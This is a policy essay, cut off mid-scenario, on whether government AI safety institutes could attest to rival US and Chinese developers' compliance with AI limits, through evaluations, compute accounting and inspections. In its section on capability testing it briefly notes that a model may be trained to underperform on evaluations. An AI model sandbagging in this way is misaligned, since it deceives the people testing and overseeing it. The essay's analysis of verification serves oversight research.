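# Government AI safety institutes as attestors for foreign rival developers

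## The institutes and the job they would be asked to do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, mainly for dangerous capabilities such as helping somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. If competing companies and governments agreed to limits on the AI they build or release, an institute could also confirm to each side that the other is keeping to them. The hardest case is the United States and China, because nearly every candidate for this job belongs to one of those two governments or to an ally of one.

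Developers want such confirmation because one that holds back may fall behind rivals that don't. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the limit that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, put on his own call for a slowdown. He wrote that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

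If a developer leads its rival by *L* months and delays its next step by *s* months while the rival delays by *r*, its lead becomes *L* − *s* + *r*. With an illustrative lead of six months, a nine-month delay leaves the developer three months behind a rival that did not delay, but still six months ahead of one that delayed just as long. The developer chooses *s* but cannot see *r*, so it has to decide how long to delay based on what it believes about *r*. A bare promise from the rival should change that belief very little, because a rival that meant to cheat would make the same promise.

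Qian doubts that the size of the lead is the real obstacle. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which Qian attributes to an anxiety about losing the race that makes people selective about evidence. Benchmarks have shown Chinese models behind American ones for the past year, but this has reassured few people. If Qian is right, a statement about a Chinese developer's conduct might not reassure any more of them. That is a serious objection, but part of the worry Qian describes is that China has some advantage it has not shown. An inspector with access to unreleased work might be able to check for one, which a benchmark cannot do.

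Neither developer has much reason to open its files to the other, though in principle it could. The material that would prove a developer had kept to a limit on training (its computing cluster logs, experiment records and unreleased models) is also what a competitor would need to catch up. Records of a model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitors that stop it from giving dangerous help) would show an attacker where those safeguards are weak. American policy also leans against sharing. Several people in Washington told Qian that they wanted tighter export controls and measures against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A government that tries to keep a model's answers out of Chinese laboratories is unlikely to let them read the model's training records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, said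 in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Attestation, evaluation and regulation

A third body could get round the difficulty by examining the records itself and passing on only its conclusion. Attestation here means a signed statement, intended for others to rely on, by a body other than the developer that the developer has kept a stated commitment. The tested developer makes the commitment and opens its records, and the attestor examines them and signs. The relying party is a rival developer, or that rival's government, which never sees the records and has to decide whether to trust the statement. Company audits work in much the same way. An auditor reads the books and signs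 an opinion, and investors act on it without seeing the books.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model able to carry out a cyberattack unaided until the model's safeguards pass an agreed test. An institute could give one of the developer's models a series of hacking tasks and report how many it completes. Measuring a model in this way is called evaluation, and an institute can do it whether or not the developer has promised anything. The institute can evaluate an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters have been published, without the developer's help, but it needs that help for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release.

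An attestation may rest on evaluations, but the attestor also needs the exact wording of the promise, evidence that the model it tested is the one the promise covers, and some knowledge of what the developer has been doing with models that nobody sent for testing. A developer could break its promise and still pass the evaluation by submitting one well-behaved model and quietly giving customers access to another.

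Regulation also differs from attestation, because a regulator can demand documents, forbid a release and impose a fine. An attestor has none of these powers. The pressure on the company comes instead from the relying party, which may drop its own restraint if the attestor reports a breach or reports nothing. Lacking legal powers over a foreign company therefore does not by itself rule out an institute, but the institute depends entirely on the company's consent for access and on the relying party's willingness to believe its reports.

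An institute needs more than skill at evaluation to do this job. A Chinese developer might accept that an American institute measures models very well, but might still refuse to give it an unreleased model or to believe it when it vouches for a company in San Francisco.

### The candidates

The American candidate has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and kept the centre inside NIST. In autumn 2026 it became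 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The duties listed on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeat those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include assessing the systems of "adversary" countries, but not confirming to anybody that a foreign developer has kept a commitment.

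Rishi Sunak's government launched Britain's AI Safety Institute around the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, building it from a frontier AI taskforce it had set up earlier that year. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is usually called UK AISI to distinguish it from the other institutes.

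China has no single agency of this kind. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, laboratories and research institutes that presents itself abroad as the counterpart to the safety institutes. It appeared in February 2025, around the Paris AI summit. Its members still belong to their own parent bodies, and the association's name on a document would not by itself show which part of the Chinese state, if any, backed it.

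Whether an institute is the home or rival institute depends on the developer under test. For an American company, CAISI is the home institute, because it belongs to the government under which the company operates, and a Chinese body would be the rival institute. For a Chinese company, these roles are reversed. UK AISI is a third-country institute in both cases, since Britain is neither the developer's own government nor its main rival. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and a relying party in Beijing will take that into account when judging UK AISI's attestations.

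### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Any such role for the institutes would need the consent of two governments that resumed official talks on AI only in 2026, after a previous dialogue in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, promised to end a two-year freeze. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Bessent described the aim at the time as a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". This is an awkward basis for mutual commitments, because a protocol against non-state actors puts the burden on third parties and need not limit either government's own developers,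 and a government that talks because it is ahead may reconsider if its lead shrinks.

Little happened in public until September. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote before that month's summit that there were few details about the dialogue and little trust on either side. He added that earlier efforts had turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead talks in mid-September, the first official ones of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where, according to War on the Rocks (2026), the American side proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that involve national security.

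Both governments announced the result after Xi's visit to Washington at the end of the month. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side, and they are nearly identical except for the name. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides are to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

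War on the Rocks points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification or enforcement. The article classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals slightly more transparent to each other, and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such a line carries only what the sender chooses to send, so Beijing could use it to report an accident, but it would not help Washington discover one that Beijing preferred to hide.

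On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent described plans closer to the institutes' own work. The dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same remarks, he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Each side would learn how the other examines models, but not whether it had examined a particular model or what the tests had found. The exchange could still be useful groundwork, since two governments that disagree about what counts as a failed test will also disagree about what an attestation certifies.

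The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added promises but very little text. According to the Chinese readout, the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later, in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would draw them up or how they would apply to the two countries, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two governments.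 If so, he would be more likely to accept an arrangement between national institutes than a new world inspectorate.

Bessent described a more definite commitment from Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This extends a 2024 agreement between the two governments that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. No attestor could check conduct against the commitment as it stands, because it has no agreed wording and "involved" could mean a general who weighs each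 strike or a clerk who presses a key.

Above all, the talks lack anybody to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that when leaders endorse a dialogue without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the result is "a channel rather than a process". The safety institutes are the obvious bodies to do the technical work. Authority to follow up is a separate problem, and politics has been getting in the way. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing sees a quarrel inside the American administration and does not know whom it can talk to.

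There was no sign of a new agreement on AI in the first days of December. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, spoke in Washington of seeking "strategic stability" with China, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump was to meet Xi within days, for the fourth time that year. They were to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Xi's attendance looked less certain in RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*, a Polish report of 4 December in which Trump said only that China would be represented in some form.

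## Stating the claim and weighing an interested government's word

If Washington and Beijing agree on a limit, what an attestor has to see will depend on its wording. An inspector could check a promise to release no model that completes more than a fifth of the tasks in a named hacking test, but not a promise that "our models are safe". Most commitments that developers might make reduce to five claims, which require very different access.

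| Claim | What the attestor has to see | What it would learn besides |
|---|---|---|
| A model stays below a dangerous-capability threshold | The public model, or the unreleased one before launch, in a version without safeguards | How good the next product is, and where it is weak |
| The model's safeguards meet a standard | The system as customers use it, its filters and monitors, and logs of changes to them | Which attacks get through |
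| The developer keeps its weights secure | Premises, network plans, access records and staff | How somebody might steal the weights |
| No training run exceeded an agreed limit | Chip counts, cluster logs, training records and data centres | The size, timing and recipe of future models |
| The developer reported its incidents | Internal incident files, system logs and staff who can speak freely | Unrepaired faults, customers' names and the attackers' methods |

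### What it takes to check each claim

A capability threshold is most useful when the model is tested before release, which requires the developer's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three conditions for such a test. The evaluator must know that it has the right model. The developer must be able to keep the model's weights secret (the trained parameters, which anyone who copies them can run), and the evaluator must be able to do the same with its test questions. The test must also reveal the model's actual capabilities.

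Cryptography can help with identity and secrecy. The evaluator computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights and code, during the test and again when the model is in use. Matching hashes show that the model is the same. The computation can run in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, though Scher and Thiergart are unsure that present chips would withstand a determined state. UK AISI has tried the method with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that these trials used only small systems not in production.

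Bringing out a model's full ability is harder, because a low score may mean a weak model, a clumsy test or a model trained to underperform. Auditors also want a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Even then, they can report only that they found nothing dangerous in the time they had. Brundage and colleagues, for example, offer a sample conclusion that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

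Safeguards raise a different difficulty because they can change after the test. A developer can relax a filter, give the model a new tool or send some customers to another version, and any of these changes may invalidate the result. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change, which requires someone to keep monitoring the live system. An attestation about safeguards also depends on the security of the weights, because the attestor needs to know that no copy of the model is running elsewhere without its filters. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to establish this is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres.

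A developer would probably be most reluctant to let a foreign government check its security. The inspector has to learn where the weights are, who can reach them and how an intruder might get in, and a rival institute belongs to a government whose intelligence services may want that information. Testing the public product is not enough, because a company can protect its customer service well and leave its training systems exposed. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Talking to employees would give away less. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that whistleblower programmes could reveal whether most staff work under security rules that plainly affect their daily routine, but this would not show whether the rules would stop a foreign intelligence service.

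An attestor can check a limit on training by accounting for computing time. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, which gives it 2 million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors can confirm how 1.9 million of those were used, 100,000 remain unexplained, and the attestor can sign as long as the forbidden run would need more than that. For a developer with ten times as many chips, the same 5% gap would be a million chip-days, which might be enough for the forbidden run, so large developers need tighter accounting than small ones.

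To confirm the logs, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also use power meters to estimate the total computing the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe both methods, but expect that a cheat could get round technical methods until research has progressed substantially. Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. Somebody would still have to decide from that evidence whether the work broke the rules.

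A commitment to report incidents is difficult to check because an institute can read every report a developer filed and still not learn of one it left out. Brundage and colleagues propose randomly sampling logs, comparing internal files with public ones, and rewarding whistleblowers. A large staff helps inspectors because it contains many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on the list for Google's Gemini, though they warn that automation may shrink such teams. An employee also takes a far greater risk in talking to a foreign government than to a company auditor, and Scher and Thiergart mention asylum guarantees as one form of protection.

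### Models that nobody submitted for testing

A developer's promise to have no model above the threshold covers everything on its computers, and only the developer knows what is there. More tests of the one model it submitted, however good, will not show that the developer kept its promise.

The gap is wide because a developer never has just one model. Brundage and colleagues list intermediate versions saved during training, internal research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can establish that the best-known product is under control and still miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. According to Baker and colleagues, checking only what the public can use would also not reveal a model that a developer or government uses privately for cyberattacks, and a dishonest developer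 might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them specially prepared answers.

A developer could hide a model by training it under a false description on computers the inspectors know about, or by using computers they don't know about. It could also move the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer, an evasion listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will take whichever route is least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch 95% of breaches involving a declared model but only 20% of those involving a hidden one, the relying party should assume a detection rate close to 20%. Improving the test of the declared model from 95% to 99% would make almost no difference.

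Hidden data centres are hard to find below a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by their cooling equipment. The equivalent of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling. Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sales and ownership records help, but they are incomplete. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. The figure of 10,000 chips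 comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much deception an audit could withstand. At their two lower levels, which take from a few weeks to many months and might cost from $300,000 to more than $1 million, auditors cannot detect an undisclosed training run. With several years of continuous access and a full accounting of computing time, they could probably detect a major one. Only at the highest level, which the paper calls "treaty-grade" and links to cooperation between the United States and China, could auditors expect to find fairly small hidden runs by a well-resourced developer that was cheating. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

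An honest institute can sign a narrower statement, for example that the model with a given hash scored below the threshold on a given date. That statement would be true and of some use, but the relying party would have to judge the risk of undeclared models from other evidence, chiefly its own government's intelligence.

### What a finding is worth when the institute has an interest

An institute's access determines how many breaches it can find, and its government's interests may determine how many it reports. A relying party has to allow for both when it reads a clean finding (a statement that the developer kept its commitment) or an adverse finding (a statement that the developer broke it). It can do this by estimating the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the developer kept the commitment divided by the probability of the same finding if the developer broke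 it. Multiplying the odds that the developer kept the commitment, as judged before the finding, by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In this illustrative example, a relying party starts out 70% confident that a foreign developer kept its commitment. The home institute is lenient and gives a clean finding with probability 0.98 if the developer kept the commitment and 0.70 if it broke it. The rival institute is hostile and gives a clean finding with probability 0.40 if the developer kept the commitment and 0.05 if it broke it. Out of 1,000 such cases, the developer would have kept its commitment in 700.

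| Finding | Cases where the developer kept its word | Cases where it broke it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, from the lenient home institute | 700 × 0.98 = 686 | 300 × 0.70 = 210 | 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4 | 686 / 896 = 77% |
| Adverse, from the lenient home institute | 700 × 0.02 = 14 | 300 × 0.30 = 90 | 0.02 / 0.30 = 0.07 | 14 / 104 = 13% |
| Clean, from the hostile rival institute | 700 × 0.40 = 280 | 300 × 0.05 = 15 | 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 | 280 / 295 = 95% |
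| Adverse, from the hostile rival institute | 700 × 0.60 = 420 | 300 × 0.95 = 285 | 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 | 420 / 705 = 60% |

When a home institute clears its own country's developer, the relying party learns little, because the institute would probably have cleared it anyway. The same is true when a rival institute condemns a foreign competitor. A finding is more informative when it goes against the institute's interest. The developer in the earlier example has a six-month lead and is considering a nine-month delay. If it delays because the home institute cleared its competitor, there is a 23% risk that the competitor did not delay and that the developer will end up three months behind. The risk falls to 5% if the clean finding comes from the rival institute.

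The informative findings are the less common ones. In the 1,000 cases, the home institute reports a breach 104 times and the rival institute gives a clean finding 295 times, so most of the time the relying party would receive a statement that barely changes its mind.

The home institute may clear so many developers that broke their word partly because it misses breaches, not only because it is lenient. An institute that discovers half of all breaches and reports 60% of those would report 30% of breaches and give a clean finding in the other 70%, as in the example. If it reported every breach it discovered but still discovered only half, a clean finding would raise the relying party's confidence that the developer kept its word from 70% to 82%. If it discovered 95% of breaches but stayed as lenient as before, that confidence would rise to 84%. With both improvements, it would rise to 98%.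 The relying party should therefore ask what the institute could see as well as whom it works for.

Hostility cannot make up for missing access either. Suppose the breach would be a hidden model, and the rival institute has examined only the declared one. The institute sees the same evidence whether or not the developer cheated, so it gives a clean finding 40% of the time in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the relying party's confidence stays at 70%. The 95% in the table applies only to breaches the hostile institute had a real chance of discovering.

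### Trade deals, guesses and refused access

The example also assumes that a rival government always wants to find fault, but a government that wants a trade deal may offer a clean finding as part of it. Suppose there is one chance in five that the government has ordered its institute to clear the developer whatever the evidence shows. The probability of a clean finding rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52 if the developer kept its commitment and to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 if it did not. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.2, and a clean finding now raises the probability that the developer kept its commitment from 70% to only 83%. An American company that relied on its own government's institute to check a Chinese competitor would have to consider what else Washington wanted from Beijing at the time. Similarly, a government that has quarrelled with one of its own developers may welcome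 an adverse finding, which then deserves less weight than the table gives it.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. There is no public record of attestations that later proved right or wrong, and the nearest substitute is an institute's past assessments of rival countries' models. The uncertainty matters most where the numbers are small. If the hostile institute clears 15% of the developers that broke their word rather than 5%, its clean finding raises a relying party's confidence from 70% to 86% instead of 95%. The starting point also matters, since a relying party that began at 30% would reach only 77% after the hostile institute's clean finding and 38% after the home institute's. Two honest readers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same finding. I would treat the example as a reason to ask which way an institute leans, but would not use its percentages to set policy.

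A hostile institute is also unlikely to gain access. Without a treaty, the developer has to consent, and an innocent developer has good reasons to keep a rival government away from its unreleased models. Suppose the relying party is 70% confident that the developer kept its word, and that 90% of developers that kept their word would refuse inspection, as would 98% of those that broke it. A refusal would then lower the relying party's confidence only to 68%, while consent would raise it to 92% before the inspection began. A treaty that obliged both sides to admit inspectors would change this, because refusing would itself break the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a state will not cooperate.

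Findings may also be inconclusive. An anomaly in a power reading can have an innocent cause, and an informant may have only a suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier in this position should ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or team more closely, then demand more intrusive access, and in extreme cases ask the developer to switch off some of its computers during the inquiry. A lenient institute could call every breach inconclusive, so the relying party would benefit from agreeing in advance how long a question may stay open before it counts as an adverse finding.

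### Who should do the verifying

Researchers on verification have mostly worked out what inspectors should examine, but not who should send them. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, from satellite images to inspections of developers' offices, and allow for either national or international inspectors. They leave the design of institutions to later work, along with how to verify model evaluations, the safety institutes' main skill. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

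Baker and colleagues also set institutional design aside, but they do compare inspection by a third party with inspection by a rival government. A developer or government under inspection may more easily trust a third party not to steal its secrets or tamper with its equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up and may be less effective, partly because it lacks the intelligence services of a major power. As a compromise, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews. Nuclear arms control has used both third-party and direct inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects many states on behalf of all, while Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

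They add that a country with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to verify China's compliance, and China to verify America's, because each has an interest in catching the other. That interest is a good reason to expect a rival to search hard, but it also gives the rival a reason to exaggerate what it finds. A third country could reasonably be reassured if the United States searched hard and reported no breach by China, but it would want to see the evidence before accepting an accusation.

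Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence. But they think that governments will probably have to take part in treaty-grade audits, to supply legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information, and that the audit teams may need security clearances and members from several countries. A safety institute can provide the government connection, but that connection will make it hard for the institute to show that it is politically independent.

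Scher and Thiergart, who use the example of the American and Chinese governments checking each other, observe that outside evaluations of AI models now rest almost entirely on trust that the developer is not working against the evaluator, an assumption that fails between rival states. Inspectors who can read a developer's code could replace some of the missing technology, but they would create new security risks, and it may be hard to trust people who work for a foreign government. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might one day build an AI system together to run the tests and report only the result. Each side would then have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the system.

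Choosing the inspectors involves a similar compromise. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the choice of verifiers affects both the security risk and the chance that governments will accept the scheme, and states have to balance these against their need for well-founded confidence. Its example is a technical body with staff from some of the countries that signed the agreement.

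*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have the United States and China each run their own verification alongside a common body, using satellites, intercepted signals and other means that need no permission. According to the commentary, the IAEA has benefited from intelligence from member states, as in the case of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. A safety institute could likewise attest only to the models a developer declares and leave the search for hidden ones to each side's intelligence services. Those services could reassure their own government but would struggle to convince anyone else without revealing how they knew.

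## National security duties, cleared staff and a rival's secrets

Leaving the search for hidden models to the intelligence services would suit a foreign developer only if the institute did not share its findings with them. Otherwise, a company that opened its records to an evaluator would also be opening them to a foreign government's spies. The risk depends on the institute's duties, its staff and the offices that receive its findings. Official documents and job advertisements provide some information about these.

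### What the two governments ask of their institutes

Several of CAISSI's duties would worry a Chinese developer. The centre has to assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but NIST lists the search for backdoors, security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" only for adversaries' systems. CAISSI also has to work on evaluations with the Defense Department and US intelligence agencies, and to help secure US dominance of international standards. The standards duty matters for attestation because the two sides would first have to agree on a test, and CAISSI would negotiate under instructions to make the American standard prevail.

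The U.S. Department of Commerce also said in 2025 that the centre would work regularly with other parts of the department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. An evaluator who checks a limit on training has to count the developer's chips. A Chinese company that had bought smuggled Nvidia chips would therefore be showing them to an organisation that works regularly with the agency that pursues smugglers.

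In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI, including tracking "strategic competition" with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The other three concern the spread of American AI at home, its adoption abroad and its secure use, and none of the five involves a service to a foreign company.

The lawyer would also see that an agreement might be possible, because CAISI may sign voluntary agreements with "private sector" developers and the list does not restrict these to American companies. An institute with national security duties can still measure accurately, and the Commerce Department could add attestation to the list. But as the list stands, an official who passed a Chinese company's secrets to an American spy agency could plausibly claim to be doing their job. A confidentiality agreement would have to override those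 duties explicitly.

The British documents are milder. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's name change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

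A foreign developer would probably care more about the institute's partners than about its new name. They include the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

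Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This is much closer to what an attestor needs than the American wording, because it applies the same duty to Chinese and American models. But in a statement to Parliament dated the same day (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government promised to share the institute's research with Britain's allies, which include the United States but not China.

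UK AISI and CAISI already work closely together. NIST lists UK AISI among the partners that have memorandums of understanding with CAISI, with terms that include access to models and confidential sharing of results. According to NIST, the two institutes jointly tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for security problems. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that their governments have also promised to exchange staff between the institutes. It is unclear from NIST's summary whether the memorandum would cover findings about a Chinese developer. Beijing would probably assume that it does and see the third-country institute as another route to the rival.

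UK AISI has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the UK government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's original home, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

### Who can work there

The strictest staffing rule in the available job notices is American. A CAISI notice for a lead biologist on chemical and biological evaluations requires applicants to be US citizens who already hold a Top Secret/SCI clearance. SCI, or sensitive compartmented information, is intelligence restricted to officials admitted to a particular programme. The stated reason is that the post needs "immediate access to classified intelligence". A jobs website also labels two NIST posts, *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* and *AI Standards Architect*, as open only to US citizens,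 though the label is the website's own.

Britain is more open to foreign staff. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and can sponsor visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. Other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Some posts need no vetting. The lower clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires at least ten.

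Requirements for individual British posts vary widely. The table draws on the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* and *Director AISI*, and on *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. It also includes the American biologist post for comparison.

| Post | Clearance | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI lead biologist | Top Secret/SCI, already held | US citizens |
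| UK AISI chemical and biological scientist | Developed Vetting | "Largely restricted to UK nationals" |
| UK AISI strategic awareness researcher | Security Check, and Developed Vetting if required | People with at least two years of UK residence |
| UK AISI cyber and autonomous systems staff | Baseline check, with eligibility for a counter-terrorist check strongly preferred | Possibly any nationality |
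| UK AISI director | Security Check | British and Irish nationals, and some Commonwealth, European and Turkish nationals |

A Chinese citizen could therefore join parts of UK AISI's technical staff, but would have little chance of joining its chemical and biological team. The scientist in that team leads the institute's critical review of developers' own safeguard assessments and oversees its joint work with developers. At least in this field, the staff who get closest to a developer's safeguards also hold the highest clearance. The notices don't show how many of UK AISI's roughly 200 staff, or of CAISI's smaller team, hold a clearance.

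These rules would also complicate the multinational teams that Brundage and colleagues propose for treaty-grade audits. Each government grants clearances for its own secrets, and neither the US nor the UK would clear a Chinese official. A joint team would have to work without classified information or have its Chinese members leave the room whenever it came up.

Some of the staff come from the intelligence services. In autumn 2025 Transformer reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, had become UK AISI's interim director, and the institute confirmed it. In August 2026 he returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, replaced him. There is no sign that Beaumont misused anything he learned, and governments often move officials between agencies.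 But a foreign developer that had shown UK AISI an unreleased model during his tenure would know that the institute's head had since returned to an intelligence agency. The institute also expects its permanent director to lead its dealings with the national security community and to secure the cooperation of leading AI developers.

### Where American findings go

In Washington, the institute's formal link to the security agencies is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with the institute as chair. The first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were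 taking part. They share equipment and specialists, and work together to assess risks and attack models to find weaknesses.

TRAINS also aims to distribute its findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space", according to NIST. The NSA, which defends American networks, could use them to prepare for attacks that a new model makes possible. It also collects intelligence abroad, and a finding about a foreign company's weaknesses would help it do that.

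CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI show the terms that American developers accept. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* explains that developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI's listed duties include leading "unclassified evaluations", but its work with other agencies evidently goes beyond these.

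These terms may be acceptable to Google or Microsoft, because their own government learns about the weaknesses and has reason to want them repaired. A Chinese developer that signed the same agreement would give an unprotected model to evaluators who might come from the NSA, in a room that no Chinese official could enter.

### One flaw, followed through the government

Suppose CAISSI has agreed to attest that a Chinese developer keeps its weights secure. During the inspection, an evaluator notices that the nightly backup account can read the weights and that a former contractor's password still opens this account from outside the building, so anyone who knew this could copy the model.

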